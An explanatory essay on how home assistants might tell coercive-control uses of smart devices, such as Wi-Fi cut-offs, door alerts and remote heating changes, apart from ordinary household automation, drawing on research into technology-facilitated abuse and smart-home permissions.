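# Telling abusive device commands apart from ordinary household automation requests

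## Why the same household command can be convenience or control

A home assistant is software that turns spoken or typed requests into actions by connected devices, such as switching on a lamp, locking a door or recording with a camera. Many now run on a language model, so people can phrase requests however they like. Ordinary requests include "turn off the Wi-Fi at 10pm", "alert me when the front door opens" and "keep the garage locked".

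A parent could give all three commands without anyone in the house minding. Someone else could give the same three, word for word, to stop a partner from calling friends, track when the partner goes out and keep the partner from using the car. Neither person breaks into an account or hides a gadget. The requester, meaning the person who gives the command, may own every device involved and use each of them for its ordinary purpose. The two cases differ in facts about the people in the household, and a home assistant has very few of those facts when it receives the request.

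### How a connected home works

*Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), a guide from eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, describes smart devices as physical objects that connect to the internet, sense their surroundings and share the data, so that software can automate tasks or trigger actions. When a sensor on a front door registers movement, it sends a message to an app, which alerts somebody's phone. When a smart lock receives a message, a small motor turns the bolt. The router, which connects the home to the internet, can block traffic for one phone or for the whole house. Because these messages can travel over the internet, the person sending or receiving them may be in the next room or in another country.

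Some commands end once the device has acted, while others create a standing rule that runs on a schedule or trigger until someone removes it. "Alert me when the front door opens" is almost certainly a standing rule, and "keep the garage locked" probably is too. "Turn off the Wi-Fi at 10pm" could mean tonight or every night, so the assistant has to guess or ask.

A household system also has an account holder, the person whose account administers the devices and who decides who else may use them. The Google Home app, for example, divides a household into Admins and Members. An Admin can add or remove people and devices, delete the home from the app, and look through anything the devices have recorded. A Member can use the basic controls and watch a camera's live picture. Only an Admin can give a Member more access, using two switches. The Settings switch lets the Member change how devices behave,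 manage the home's Wi-Fi, and add, edit or delete automations, which is Google's word for standing rules. The Activity switch lets the Member see the history of the cameras, the locks, the network and who was at home.

Suppose an Admin sets up a nightly Wi-Fi cut-off, a door alert and a garage rule. A Member with both switches off cannot change or delete those rules, or check afterwards when they ran. That Member might be a nine-year-old or a spouse. Google makes young children's accounts Members with both switches off by default. An adult whose Admin leaves the switches off has much the same powers, plus a few extras such as control over parental filters. Google advises people to make a trusted partner an Admin, which gives both partners all the powers, including the power to remove each other. Whoever set up the home decides whether to follow that advice.

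Home Assistant, a home-automation platform, provides one of the few detailed public accounts of what a language model receives with a household request. According to its developer documentation, the model gets the words of the request, a list of devices that the household has chosen to expose to it, and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to read or change something. Each request also includes five context fields: the software agent handling the request, a general context record, the language, the name of the assistant, and the device on which the person started the conversation. The built-in interface does not let the model perform administrative tasks. Home Assistant also offers a wider set of tools that reaches everything in the system, but only administrators can use it.

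According to a reply in *LLM Static Context*, a forum thread on the platform, the model must call a tool even to get the current state of the house, because readings change too often to include in its standing instructions. Household scripts, which bundle several actions under one name, also reach the model as tools. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* says that without a good description, a model can't recognize that a script exists or when to use it. So whoever writes the description for a script called "lock up for the night" determines how the model interprets its purpose.

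None of the five fields covers who else lives in the home, how the requester is related to them, or whether anyone has consented. Google's speakers can, however, learn to recognise individual voices, and many systems estimate whether anybody is home. A voice match identifies the speaker but does not establish what that person is entitled to decide for the others.

The labels that developers attach to tools also leave out what an action does to a person. On the Home Assistant platform, a developer can mark whether a tool only reads, whether it can change or remove something that already exists, whether calling it twice has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside the platform. By default, the platform treats a tool without labels as the least safe kind. These labels are a sensible way to judge whether an action might damage a system. But locking a garage is a small change to one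 device, and repeating it has no further effect, even when the lock leaves someone stranded at home.

### Coercive control and technology-facilitated abuse

The idea that regulating someone's household life can be a form of abuse comes mostly from the American sociologist Evan Stark. He talked to battered women, and to veterans with post-traumatic stress from their treatment in the military, and came to see assault as one part of a larger strategy. According to his obituary by Veteran Feminists of America (2024), the strategy also involves threats, isolation from friends and family, and cutting off access to money, food, communication and transportation. In his 2007 book *Coercive Control*, Stark argued that the main means of control was "the micro-regulation of everyday behaviors", such as how a woman dresses, cooks, socialises or looks after her children.

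Coercive control is a pattern of conduct by which one person dominates another's daily life through surveillance, isolation and regulation. Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer (2020), in *Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, note that Stark called it a "liberty crime" and trace the idea back through earlier writers on domestic violence to the late 1970s. Stark's account easily fits the three commands, because many people communicate over Wi-Fi, a door alert is a small form of surveillance, and the garage is often where the transport is.

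The important word in the definition is "pattern". The Advocates for Human Rights' *Coercive Control* (2012) contrasts Stark's view with the older one, which treated domestic violence as separate incidents and measured each by the injury it caused. Stark and Hester's *Coercive Control* (2019), a review of the research and the new laws, describes how the older view affected policing in Northumberland, in the north of England, where more than 96% of police calls about domestic abuse ended without a conviction or punishment for any crime. Officers treated each complaint as if it were the first, so a man was no more likely to be punished for his fiftieth offence than for his first.

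A home assistant that assesses each request by itself is in a similar position, and arguably a worse one, because the police were looking at acts that were already crimes. A single request to "turn off the Wi-Fi at 10pm" is not evidence of abuse, however fairly and carefully someone examines it.

After a public consultation in 2012 the British Home Office adopted a working definition of controlling behaviour, which Stark and Hester reproduce. It covers isolating a person from support, taking away the means to live independently or get away, and regulating everyday life. The wording mentions no technology, yet a router schedule or a locked garage could serve any of those ends. (England and Wales, and then Scotland, went on to pass criminal laws based on the idea.)

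Some criticisms of the concept of coercive control also apply to software. Stark and Hester report the objection that "control" and "subordination" are less tangible than physical injury, so shifting attention from incidents to patterns could undo what little progress the police had made. Other critics feared that a broad definition would let abusive men present themselves as the ones being controlled. The Advocates for Human Rights point to a similar problem in practice, with victims arrested and charged where domestic violence laws include "psychological violence". An assistant meant to recognise control faces the same risk, since the person who reports being controlled and asks for a lock or an alert as protection may be the abuser.

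Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, accounts or connected devices to monitor, harass or control someone. Coercive control through technology is one form, and eSafety lists image-based abuse and cyberstalking as others that may occur alongside it. The regulator says coercive control through technology is hard to deal with partly because distance gives little protection, so victims often feel they cannot get away from it. It can also be hard to recognise early on, especially when the abuser uses everyday devices and apps. eSafety accepts that smart devices have legitimate purposes, such as child safety and theft prevention, which are also the most natural explanations for the door alert and the locked garage.

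### What each command might mean

In a house with children, a request to turn off the Wi-Fi at night most likely comes from a parent who finds it easier to cut off the whole network at bedtime than to confiscate tablets or argue about each screen. The requester may also want to restrict only themselves, since plenty of people keep scrolling until one in the morning and would like a machine to take the choice away. Someone else may want to save the little electricity that a router uses overnight. Or four flatmates may have agreed to turn the network off at ten, after a month of somebody shouting at an online game, and the account holder enters the command. That rule is fair even though one of the flatmates may well hate it.

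In the abusive reading, the requester's partner has no mobile data and can talk to a sister or look up a support service only in the late evening. The internet cut-off prevents both. The requester may say it is for the children's sleep, and there may really be children who sleep better because of it.

"Alert me when the front door opens" is an ordinary request. People want to know that a parcel has arrived, or, if they are parents at work, that a child has come home from school. A daughter who cares for a father with dementia may want to wake up if he walks out at night. Her alert raises a question about his consent, though few people would call it abuse. A woman who has left a violent man may want to know at once if anybody comes through her door. An abuser wants the same alert to track when a partner goes out and for how long.

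The last two readings are uncomfortably similar. In both, one member of a present or former couple monitors a door because of the other and would rather the other did not know. A filter that refused door alerts whenever a request suggested trouble between partners would take a safety device away from the people who most need it.

The obvious reason to lock a garage is to prevent theft. A self-employed joiner may keep several thousand pounds' worth of tools there, and an insurer may insist on a locked door. Another reason is to keep small children away from paint, saws and cars. Locking the garage looks abusive only if the car is inside and somebody who depends on it has no way to open the door. If that person has a key, there is little reason to consider the command abusive, even when the requester's motives are bad.

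Together, the three commands would suggest abuse more strongly than any one of them alone, particularly if they all affected the same adult, but they still wouldn't settle the question. The parent of a fifteen-year-old who has started slipping out at night and borrowing the car might give the same three commands in the same week.

### Five facts missing from the command

The readings differ in ways that a reader can list, even though the command itself contains almost none of the answers.

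1. Whom the command affects. "Turn off the Wi-Fi" names a service, and everyone on the network loses it. "Alert me when the front door opens" names a door and leaves out the people who walk through it. The affected person, meaning anyone other than the requester whose movement, contact, comfort or privacy the command changes, hardly ever appears in the sentence.
2. Whether the affected person knows. The flatmates voted for their cut-off. A partner may assume that the router is faulty, and may never learn that the door sends messages.
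3. Whether the affected person has an override, which is a way to stop or reverse the effect. It might be a key, a wall switch, a phone with its own data, or the right to edit the rule in the app.
4. How long the command lasts. One evening without Wi-Fi before an exam is a different thing from every evening for a year.
5. By what authority the requester gives it. A parent has some authority over a child's bedtime, and a carer may have some over a patient's safety. Holding the account is a fact about who set up the software, and gives nobody a say over another adult's evening.

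People leave these facts out because everybody in the house already knows them, so a bare command gives no grounds for suspicion. It would sound a little strange for a parent to ask the assistant to turn off the Wi-Fi and add that the two sons affected know about it and are cross. A full explanation offers little reassurance, because a requester with something to hide could learn to give one.

An assistant could also fill in some of the five more fully than others. It can find out the duration, since it either stores the standing rule or can ask. It can find out something about overrides by checking who has permission to edit the rule, but it will not know about the spare key in the kitchen drawer. For the rest, it depends largely on what the requester says, and the requester's honesty is in doubt.

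### The "Abuse Vectors" study

The abusive readings matter because people do misuse connected devices against those around them. The broadest survey of how they do it is *Abuse Vectors* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023). Victims seldom report such cases to the authorities and no archive of them exists, so the team treated the web as an informal archive, reasoning that victims, abusers and bystanders all post about what happened.

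The researchers started by listing the devices, people and verbs in 55 pages from a preliminary search. They turned these into query templates such as "spy on [actor] using [device]" and expanded them to 25,000 search queries, partly using Google's suggestions. In October 2021 they ran the queries and collected 70,399 unique pages. A simple classifier discarded the obviously irrelevant ones, leaving 26,286. The researchers then examined 320 pages by hand, mostly in order of how many queries had returned each page, with a separate look at Reddit and Quora. They counted 162 as relevant because they mentioned both a smart device and intentional abuse through technology. These pages covered 32 types of device. Intimate partners were by far the most common targets, appearing in 118 pages, but the targets also included family members, roommates, neighbours and domestic workers such as nannies.

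To organise the material, the paper asks three things about each case. Does the victim know that the device is there, and where? Does the abuser own it, alone or jointly? And is the abuser using its primary function? The test for the last is whether the device would still be usable without that function. The answers sort the cases into four "abuse vectors", by analogy with the attack vectors of computer security:

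- Covert Spying, where the victim does not know about the device or cannot find it, as with a hidden camera.
- Unauthorized Access, where the victim knows about the device but the abuser should no longer have control of it. In one case a former partner had moved out and was still changing the thermostat.
- Repurposing, where the abuser is an owner of a device that the victim knows about and exploits a secondary function, for instance by eavesdropping through a speaker's intercom feature.
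- Intended Use, where the abuser is an owner of a known device and uses it for its main purpose.

Intended-use abuse is abuse in which a device does what its maker designed it to do, for a person with permission to use it. The three commands fall into this category, and the paper's chart of devices marks all five devices that would carry them out with Intended Use. The chart marks 14 of its 32 device types this way, including all eight that it groups as security systems.

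| Device | Command it could serve | Misuse that the paper describes | Other vector in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Wi-Fi off at 10pm | Blocking internet access from a distance | Repurposing |
| Doorbell | Front-door alert | Watching who visits and who comes and goes | Unauthorized Access |
| Motion sensor | Front-door alert | Learning when someone enters or leaves | Covert Spying |
| Lock | Front-door alert; garage locked | Locking someone in or out | Unauthorized Access |
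| Garage door opener | Garage locked | Opening the garage from a distance to get in | Repurposing |

Stephenson and colleagues note that without Wi-Fi some victims could not work, reach the people who support them or look for help, which almost exactly matches the abusive reading of the first command, the one for the router. The third command matches less closely, because it keeps a garage shut, whereas the abusers they describe open one to get in. It is closer to their reports of abusers using smart locks to restrict a victim's movement in and out of the home.

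The chart does not mark the thermostat with Intended Use, although the text gives turning the temperature too low as an example of that vector. The router is a borderline case. It would still be a good router if it could not switch off at ten, so by the paper's test the bedtime cut-off is a secondary function and its abuse is Repurposing. The paper's remedy for Repurposing is for manufacturers to find the risky extra function and close the gap. That hardly works for the cut-off, because parents want it, so in practice the Wi-Fi command is like the other two.

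Surprisingly, smart speakers don't have an Intended Use mark either. The pages the team read mostly described using speakers to eavesdrop on or harass people. An assistant that also controls the lock and the router can be used for any abuse those devices allow.

The paper calls Intended Use the "trickiest to overcome" of the four vectors because remedies that can work against others fail here. A victim who suspects a hidden camera can find it with a good enough detector, and one whose former partner still has a login can revoke it. But when the abuser lives in the home, owns the device and uses its main function, the manufacturer cannot remove that function without ruining the product, and the victim cannot simply revoke the abuser's access. This vector often arises where one person has sole control of shared devices, but the paper notes that it can also involve devices that both partners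 agreed to buy.

Stephenson and colleagues discuss prevention, but much the same reasoning applies to detection. In the other three vectors, a program could in principle look for something out of place, whether a device that should not be there, an account that should have lapsed or a feature used for an unusual purpose. In intended-use abuse, the device is in plain view, the login is valid and the feature is doing what it was designed to do. The activity log of an abusive household might therefore be identical to that of a household without abuse.

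The remaining remedies also have drawbacks. The paper suggests access controls that stop one person from monopolising the devices, along with clearer notifications and logs. It also repeats a warning from the researchers Zeng and Roesner, who are not its authors, that access controls are dual-use. For example, a rule that stops an abuser from controlling the lights remotely could equally help an abuser restrict the victim. Logs can give a victim evidence, but they can also show an abuser when the victim was at home.

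Part of the problem is how engineers think about threats. Stephenson and colleagues write that shared smart devices are designed on the default assumption that the people who share them are not adversaries. In *Threat Me Right*, Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) argue that the standard methods of threat modelling, in which designers list and rank what could go wrong with a system, focus on technical systems and suit interpersonal threats less well. They propose a method for modelling human harms and apply it to smart speakers.

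The "Abuse Vectors" findings are quite reliable as a catalogue of the kinds of misuse that people discuss online. The team checked the rest of the 500 most popular pages for anything new and found only 13 more worth coding. When they repeated the search on another search engine, DuckDuckGo, they found only one new strategy. The paper describes its list of devices as a lower bound, partly because the search covered only pages in English.

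The individual entries in the chart are weaker evidence. The team did not test whether each device could do what a page claimed. They also included plausible methods that a page only warned about, so an entry does not always represent an actual incident. The search dates from 2021, and its cases involve the apps and voice assistants of that time, so applying them to requests made to a language model is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

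The study does not measure how often such requests are abusive, or claim to. Its queries searched for abuse, and the page returned most often, for 923 queries, recommends gadgets for catching a cheating spouse. People rarely write web pages about ordinary uses, such as keeping the garage locked overnight to protect the tools inside. The 162 pages therefore cannot supply a base rate, the share of all requests of a given kind that are abusive, and "162 of 320" is not even a rough estimate of one.

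## Whether the affected person is at home when the command runs

Turning off the heating saves money in an empty house but makes anyone who is home cold. Someone's presence at home is therefore an obvious candidate for a signal, an observable fact about a request or its setting that is more common in abusive than in ordinary use.

An affected person is present if they are in the space a command changes when the change takes effect. That space is one room for a lamp and the whole house for a router. The change can take effect long after the request, as when someone alone in the house at noon asks for the Wi-Fi to turn off at 10pm, when everyone will be back.

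### Three situations that look alike

Someone who says that a command ran "while she was at home" may mean any of three things.

- Remote operation: the requester is somewhere else while another person is in the home.
- A movement trigger: the device acts because somebody moved, like a hall light that comes on when a person walks past, or the front-door alert. Such a rule never runs without a person there, so finding one there is no news.
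- A change to an occupied room: the command alters the light, heat, sound or connection where somebody is. The requester may be abroad or in the next armchair.

Knowing whether the affected person is home barely helps in judging a command like "turn off the Wi-Fi at 10pm", because most people are home at that hour. It isn't much more useful for "keep the garage locked", which can strand a person inside the house or outside it. It is more useful for commands that turn off heating or lights, since people have good reasons to do that when a house is empty and fewer when someone is home.

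### Turning off the heating from an airport

Suppose a man at an airport on a January evening uses his phone to tell the assistant at home to turn off the heating and all the lights.

In the first version of the story the house is empty. He and his partner left together that morning and forgot. The command affects nobody, and an assistant that could be sure of this would have no reason to hesitate. (It would need to be sure about the next few hours too. A partner who comes home at seven to a house that has been cooling since four was absent when the command ran, and is cold all the same.)

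If a man turns off the lights and heating while his partner is at home, she is in the dark at once and the house cools over the evening. She may have an override, but he can turn everything off again as often as she turns it on. This could be abuse, or it could be a mistake if he thinks she is at her sister's, in which case he would want to know she is home. An occupancy sensor gives the same reading in both cases, because they differ only in what he believes.

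In the last version she is in bed with a migraine and has texted him to turn everything off so that she doesn't have to get up. The assistant never received the text that makes this a favour, so the system records the same account, command and occupied house as it would if he were tormenting her.

Knowing that the house is empty is more informative than knowing that someone is home. A reliable reading that nobody is home or due back soon mostly rules out abuse with this command, but if someone is home, the command could be abusive, mistaken or kind.

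For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed three victim-survivors and 17 advocates who support them, and gathered 39 instances of abuse carried out through connected devices. Some abusers changed the temperature or made the lights flicker. In one case, the flickering kept the victim awake and the swings in temperature raised her energy bill.

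Distance makes it easier to abuse someone through home devices. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding, 2020) compares ways of stalking a partner by the effort and risk for the abuser. Following someone in person takes time, and the victim may resist or a passer-by may notice. Someone who owns the devices in a home can act immediately from anywhere and delete the history afterwards. The researchers estimated these differences rather than measuring them, but the comparison is hard to dispute. Distance also removes a deterrent, since a person who turns off the heating from inside the house gets cold too.

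In The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at 'alarming' rate, charity warns*, Emma Pickering, who leads the tech abuse team at the charity Refuge, also says that abusers once had to be in the house to change the heating or the lights but can now do so from another country. Her team received 829 referrals in 2025, up from 512 the year before. But most reports to Refuge involve wearable devices, so the increase is weak evidence about remotely controlled heating.

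### Ordinary requests with the same signal

Manufacturers also sell these devices as a way to operate an occupied home from a distance. A woman on a train warms the house for her visiting father, who cannot work the thermostat. A man at the office turns off the lights that his teenage daughter left on. If she is lying still on her bed, a motion sensor may well report an empty room, and she will be annoyed when the lights go out. A son who lives two hours away gets a message when his elderly mother first walks into her kitchen each morning. That rule depends on her movements and is useful to him only because he isn't there.

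| Request | Requester away, someone else home | Triggered by movement | Changes a room in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and lights off, house empty | No | No | No |
| The same, with a partner on the sofa | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, at the partner's request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Warming the house for a visiting father | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lights off with a teenager still in the room | Yes | No | Yes |
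| Message when an elderly mother gets up | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lights off from the next armchair, during a quarrel | No | No | Yes |

Four of the rows have identical entries, and only one of those four is likely to be abuse. Counting only commands that take something away, such as heat, light or a connection, would not fully separate them. It would stop flagging the visiting father, but it would still flag the teenager's lights and the partner with the migraine. It would also miss abuse that adds something. Stephenson and colleagues cite news reports of abusers blasting music into a victim's home, and an abuser could also make a bedroom too hot.

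### Control with both people in the room

If the signal is remote operation, it misses the abusive request in the last row of the table. The requester is in the same room as his partner and uses a spoken command to turn off the lamp she is reading by. She hears the command and knows who gave it. Flagging every change to an occupied room would catch this request, but it would also flag nearly everyone who dims the lights for a film.

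The interviews suggest that such misses could be common. Eleven of the 20 participants described abusers spying through cameras, doorbells or baby monitors that the victim knew about, typically while the couple still lived together. Four described an abuser who had moved out and kept his access. These counts don't exactly separate present from absent abusers, because a man who lives with his partner can still watch her from work. The sample is also small, and Stephenson and colleagues warn against reading much into how often a theme came up. But an assistant that checked for abuse only when the requester was away would miss at least some cases.

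The affected person's presence can also mislead when someone frightens her into giving the command herself. If she asks in her own voice for the lights to go off in the room where she is sitting, the request looks to the system like an ordinary change to her own surroundings.

### What people want permissions to depend on

In an early study, *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) examined which circumstances people want device permissions to take into account. They divided devices into capabilities, single actions such as switching on a light or watching a camera's live picture, because one device can do both harmless and sensitive things. After a pilot with 31 people, they settled on 22 capabilities and six relationships: spouse, 16-year-old, 8-year-old, visiting relative, babysitter and neighbour.

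The main study recruited 425 participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant was given one capability and said whether each of the six people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. Participants then said whether each of eight circumstances, including the time of day, the user's location and who else was at home, should affect anyone's permission.

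Averaged over the capabilities, 43.6% of people wanted permission to depend on who else was around. The user's age mattered to 78.1%, the person's recent use of the device to 51.7%, and the device's current state to only 23.7%. The user's own location mattered most for capabilities that change how a device behaves, such as creating rules that control the lights, where 68.4% thought it relevant. But the 425 people were spread over 22 capabilities, so each capability's figure comes from about 19 people, and 68.4% is probably 13 of them.

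Among people who cared about who was home, some would allow more when they were there themselves, because they could supervise, while others would allow less, because whoever wanted to use a device could ask them. An assistant that was more cautious when someone was home would suit only some of them.

Participants agreed more about the user's location. Many did not want anybody outside the house to use controls of this kind, but they made an exception for the owner and the owner's spouse, so their preferences don't support treating remote operation by either of them as a warning sign. On average, 93.5% would always give a spouse access, often because they thought that marriage should be equal. He and colleagues conclude that the presence of other people generally has no bearing on a spouse's permissions. A system built on these preferences would carry out the command from the man at the airport,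 although it would stop a babysitter from turning off the lights after she had gone home.

The preferences are reasonable for a study about granting access. Participants imagined deciding what others could do to their home, not being at home while a spouse turned off the lights from elsewhere. The paper's chart of 22 capabilities also omits turning down the heating and cutting off the Wi-Fi. He et al. acknowledge that the situations were hypothetical and that they used a convenience sample.

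There is another reason to doubt that surveys like this one capture the views of people at risk. In the interview study *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018), no participant raised the possibility of one household member using devices against another, but the paper cautions that people who are unsafe at home are less likely to volunteer for research about connected devices.

Later research has worked on putting such permissions into practice. *Situational Access Control in the Internet of Things* (Schuster, Shmatikov and Tromer, 2018) covers permissions that depend on situations such as "the user is at home", which a system can track only by combining several devices. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) describes a prototype app with location-based controls, which seven households used for a month. This is a better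 test than a questionnaire because people had to live with the results. But people in the homes studied generally got on, so the study did not test whether the controls protect anyone from a partner.

### Finding out who is home

All of this assumes an assistant can tell whether somebody is home. He, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 94 pairings of a sensor with something it might detect in a home in *SoK*, a 2021 follow-up to the survey. They judged each pairing for security, privacy and ease of use.

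Many systems use a phone's location to infer whether its owner is home, which the review describes as risky. Batteries run out, people leave phones in other rooms, and a child can pick up a parent's. The visiting father in the earlier example may not have a phone linked to the system, and an eight-year-old may have no phone at all. In both cases, the system would treat the house as empty.

The review also distinguishes detecting that a room is empty from failing to detect anyone in it. A camera with paper over the lens detects no people, but that isn't evidence that the room is empty. The distinction is important because only an empty house could show that the airport command was harmless. A system should record occupancy as "unknown" when a sensor is blocked or silent, which would happen often in many homes.

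In the abusive version of the airport story, the requester may well be the person who installed the sensors and decides where they point. The review deals mostly with children, guests and flatmates who try to get around a household's rules. It explicitly excludes domestic abusers who make the rules, and argues that protection against them has to come from something other than access control.

### The cost of watching the household

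A system that uses presence as a signal has to record that somebody is home, which is sensitive information for a person living with an abuser. Five participants in Stephenson and colleagues' study described abusers who tracked a victim's comings and goings through the logs or notifications of alarm systems, garage door openers and motion-activated lights.

Some occupancy sensors intrude less than others. According to the 2021 review, microphones also pick up conversations, and cameras capture far more than whether someone is there. Pressure sensors in the floor collect no extra data, but they are expensive and impractical to install. The review's privacy ratings concern extra data, but the harm here can come from the one fact the system needs, which is whether someone is home. If the assistant warns the man at the airport that somebody is still in the living room, it tells him where his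 partner is.

The fullest argument against protective watching is about something more ambitious. Engineers have built prototypes that listen for screams or breaking glass and would alert the police, and smart speakers could in principle do the same for threats or even for patterns of coercive control. Critics who call this idea "Big Sister" argue against developing it, on roughly these premises:

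1. A speaker can catch an assault only if it processes sound all the time. Supporters of the idea are therefore asking people to accept constant audio surveillance by large companies, whose recordings may later serve marketers, employers or the police.
2. The speaker protects a woman only if she controls its settings. Men more often buy and set up these systems, and in an abusive household she is especially unlikely to be in charge of one. It could then help her partner spy on her.
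3. Detection makes errors, and reducing false alarms (legitimate events marked as suspect) means missing more assaults. A false alarm that brings the police can itself put a woman in danger, particularly in communities with reason to fear them.
4. Detecting violence does not remove its causes or give anyone a safe place to go. A gadget may relieve governments of pressure to do those things, and lead people to blame women who do not use it.
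5. Once speakers could reliably detect an assault, manufacturers could hardly justify letting them ignore one. Opponents therefore need to object before the technology exists.

The critics accept that laws and public spending could prevent much of this, so they conclude that there is a strong presumption against the technology, but that good enough safeguards might overcome that presumption.

Much of the argument does not apply to simple occupancy sensing. A motion sensor doesn't pick up conversations. A wrong reading matters much less if the worst result is an unnecessary question about the heating, and a government is unlikely to present occupancy sensing as its policy on domestic violence. It is also too late to follow the advice to object early, because shops already sell occupancy sensors and people have them at home.

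The premise about settings fully applies. An account holder can often see the sensor history, as an Admin can in the Google Home app. The surveillance premise also regains some force as readings accumulate, because a single reading shows that somebody is home, but a month of readings shows when the affected person gets up, when she goes out and how long she stays away.

The argument does not rule out checking whether someone is home when a remote command arrives, provided the assistant uses a reading the home already produces, keeps it from the requester and then discards it. Adding sensors for this purpose, or storing their readings, would be much harder to defend, because knowing that someone is home reveals so little about the requester's intentions.

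## Whether the affected person knows about the command

People can complain about a rule, plan around it or ask for its removal only if they know about it. If nobody has told them, they may notice that the internet keeps failing at ten but not know why. Most secrets in a household are just things that nobody got round to mentioning, but one form of secrecy is probably a more promising signal of abuse than presence.

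### Four degrees of knowledge

An affected person may know about a command to one of four degrees:

- Agreed: they understood what the command would do and accepted it.
- Told: they know about it, but the requester did not ask for their consent, or went ahead without it.
- Not told: the requester never mentioned it.
- Concealed: the requester asked the assistant to keep the action from them.

An assistant can detect concealment from the request, but not whether the affected person has been told about the command. "Alert me when the front door opens" reads the same whether or not the household discussed it. The assistant could ask whether everyone knows, but it would have to take the requester's word for the answer, so it can hardly treat a failure to tell someone as a signal.

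Secrecy would be a weak sign of abuse even if the assistant could observe it, because most people never tell others about the routines they set up. Suppose every abusive requester kept quiet about a door alert, and nine in ten ordinary requesters did too. Learning that the requester had told nobody would then multiply the odds of abuse by only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1.

A request for concealment could reveal much more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 20 abusive requesters asked the assistant to hide the alert, compared with one in 500 ordinary requesters. Such a request would multiply the odds of abuse by 25, but relying on it alone would miss 19 of every 20 abusive requesters. It seems right that this evidence would be strong but rare. Few people of either kind will ask for concealment, because saying nothing is usually enough.

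Past agreement to a device offers limited reassurance, because someone who agreed to a door sensor when the relationship was happy may not have agreed to what her partner does with it now. *Smart Homes, Smart Harms* (Knittel, 2023), a dissertation based on interviews with survivors in Michigan and posts on a Reddit advice forum, describes devices that survivors accepted at first but that became tools of harm as the abuse got worse.

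### The door alert in each degree

Suppose a couple agree to get front-door alerts on both their phones after a nearby burglary. Each can now tell when the other comes and goes, and neither minds. This use of the command is about as harmless as any, provided that either of them could have refused. But a woman who is afraid of her husband may also agree, and he can then tell the assistant, more or less truthfully, that she is fine with it.

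In another house, the husband tells his wife over dinner that his phone now buzzes when the door opens. He might be making small talk about a new gadget. But if she was planning to visit a sister he dislikes, he might also be warning her.

How much he tells her also matters. *Who Cares?* (2025) asked 761 people in the United States to rate how acceptable it was for data to pass from a smart home to somebody else in various situations, including shared housing and domestic work. Who received the data and for what purpose affected the answers most. People found it more acceptable to share logs of how someone had used a device than to share audio or video. A door alert is closer to a log than to a recording, so many people might accept one fairly easily. But a wife who knows only that the door has a sensor doesn't know who gets the messages or why, which are the two facts that most affected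 people's answers.

For the third degree, suppose the husband is at work and expecting a parcel. He sets up the alert and forgets to delete the rule after the parcel arrives. Three months later he still gets alerts, and he has unintentionally learned that his wife goes out at ten on Tuesdays. A man who wanted to know her movements would have set up the same alert and said no more to the assistant. He would have no reason to mention secrecy, since the messages already go only to his phone.

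In the fourth degree, he adds, "and don't let my wife find out." This is the first degree in which the wording itself gives the assistant evidence about the household, though it needs careful interpretation. Someone who says "Alert me silently" probably wants less noise because of a sleeping baby or a meeting. "Don't announce it on the kitchen speaker" could be meant to reduce noise or to hide the alert. The request is most informative when the user names someone who lives in the house and wants to hide from them a rule about their own movements. A user who asks to hide the price of a new thermostat from his wife is also concealing something, but he isn't restricting or monitoring her.

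### What owners disclose and what other people want to know

Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) provide the best numbers on people who live with or near somebody else's devices, in *I would have to evaluate their objections*. They studied "incidental users", their term for people who encounter smart devices that someone else owns, controls and configures. They held five focus groups with 21 people in total, then used the results to write a survey for 386 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender and race.

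Almost everyone had been an incidental user somewhere, usually at a friend's or relative's house, but only 45 people (12%) reported a device in their own home that they did not own. Cobb and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound, which it must be, because people cannot report a device they have never noticed. One survey respondent admitted never really paying attention. A focus-group participant had no idea what one strange device was, though it belonged to the head of the household and had sensors all over the house.

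The survey asked people to imagine that somebody else's device made them uncomfortable, and to rate what would help. Being able to find out when a device is present was "very important" to 70%. Knowing what data it will collect and knowing when it is collecting were each very important to 73%, but knowing its exact location was very important to only 55%. So people would like to know much more than owners probably tell them. An owner's silence may still be inconsiderate, but it is too common to indicate abuse.

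When asked hypothetically, 76% of owners said they would turn off or move a device that made someone they live with uncomfortable, 15% said they would not, and the rest said it depended. Only 36% said they would do so for someone working in the home, such as a babysitter. Many of those who said it depended wanted to hear the other person's reasons first and judge whether they were good.

Only six of the 386 respondents described talking to an owner about a device. The question was optional and open-ended, so the true number is surely higher, but other answers suggest why people keep quiet. One respondent wrote that it wasn't their place to decide what friends and relatives use. A focus-group participant worried that raising a privacy concern makes a person look suspicious. An affected person who knows about a rule and has never objected may therefore have agreed to it, or may have wanted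 to avoid the conversation.

The survey had no question about how often owners tell people about their devices. Its questions also covered devices rather than commands, and a housemate can know about a doorbell without knowing about an alert attached to it.

He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, including people who dealt with smart cameras and speakers both at work and at home. They cite an earlier finding that owners are more reluctant to disclose devices to domestic workers than to family or friends. It is ordinary, though arguably bad, for a nanny's employers never to mention the camera in the hall. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) summarises research in which the owner's family and friends tend to worry less about their data than strangers do. That may be one reason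 why couples never discuss a door sensor, even though a partner is the person whose movements it records most often.

### Secrecy that nobody asks for

A camera without a viewing light looks the same whether or not someone is watching remotely. A viewing light helps only if the person can see it and knows what it means. A speaker's intercom feature may open with a chime or a change of colour, but someone who is running a bath or asleep will miss both. The requester doesn't have to hide anything in these cases, because the device shows so few signs of what it is doing.

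Privacy policies are not much help either. According to *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), manufacturers write them for owners and rarely explain what happens to the data of other people a device records.

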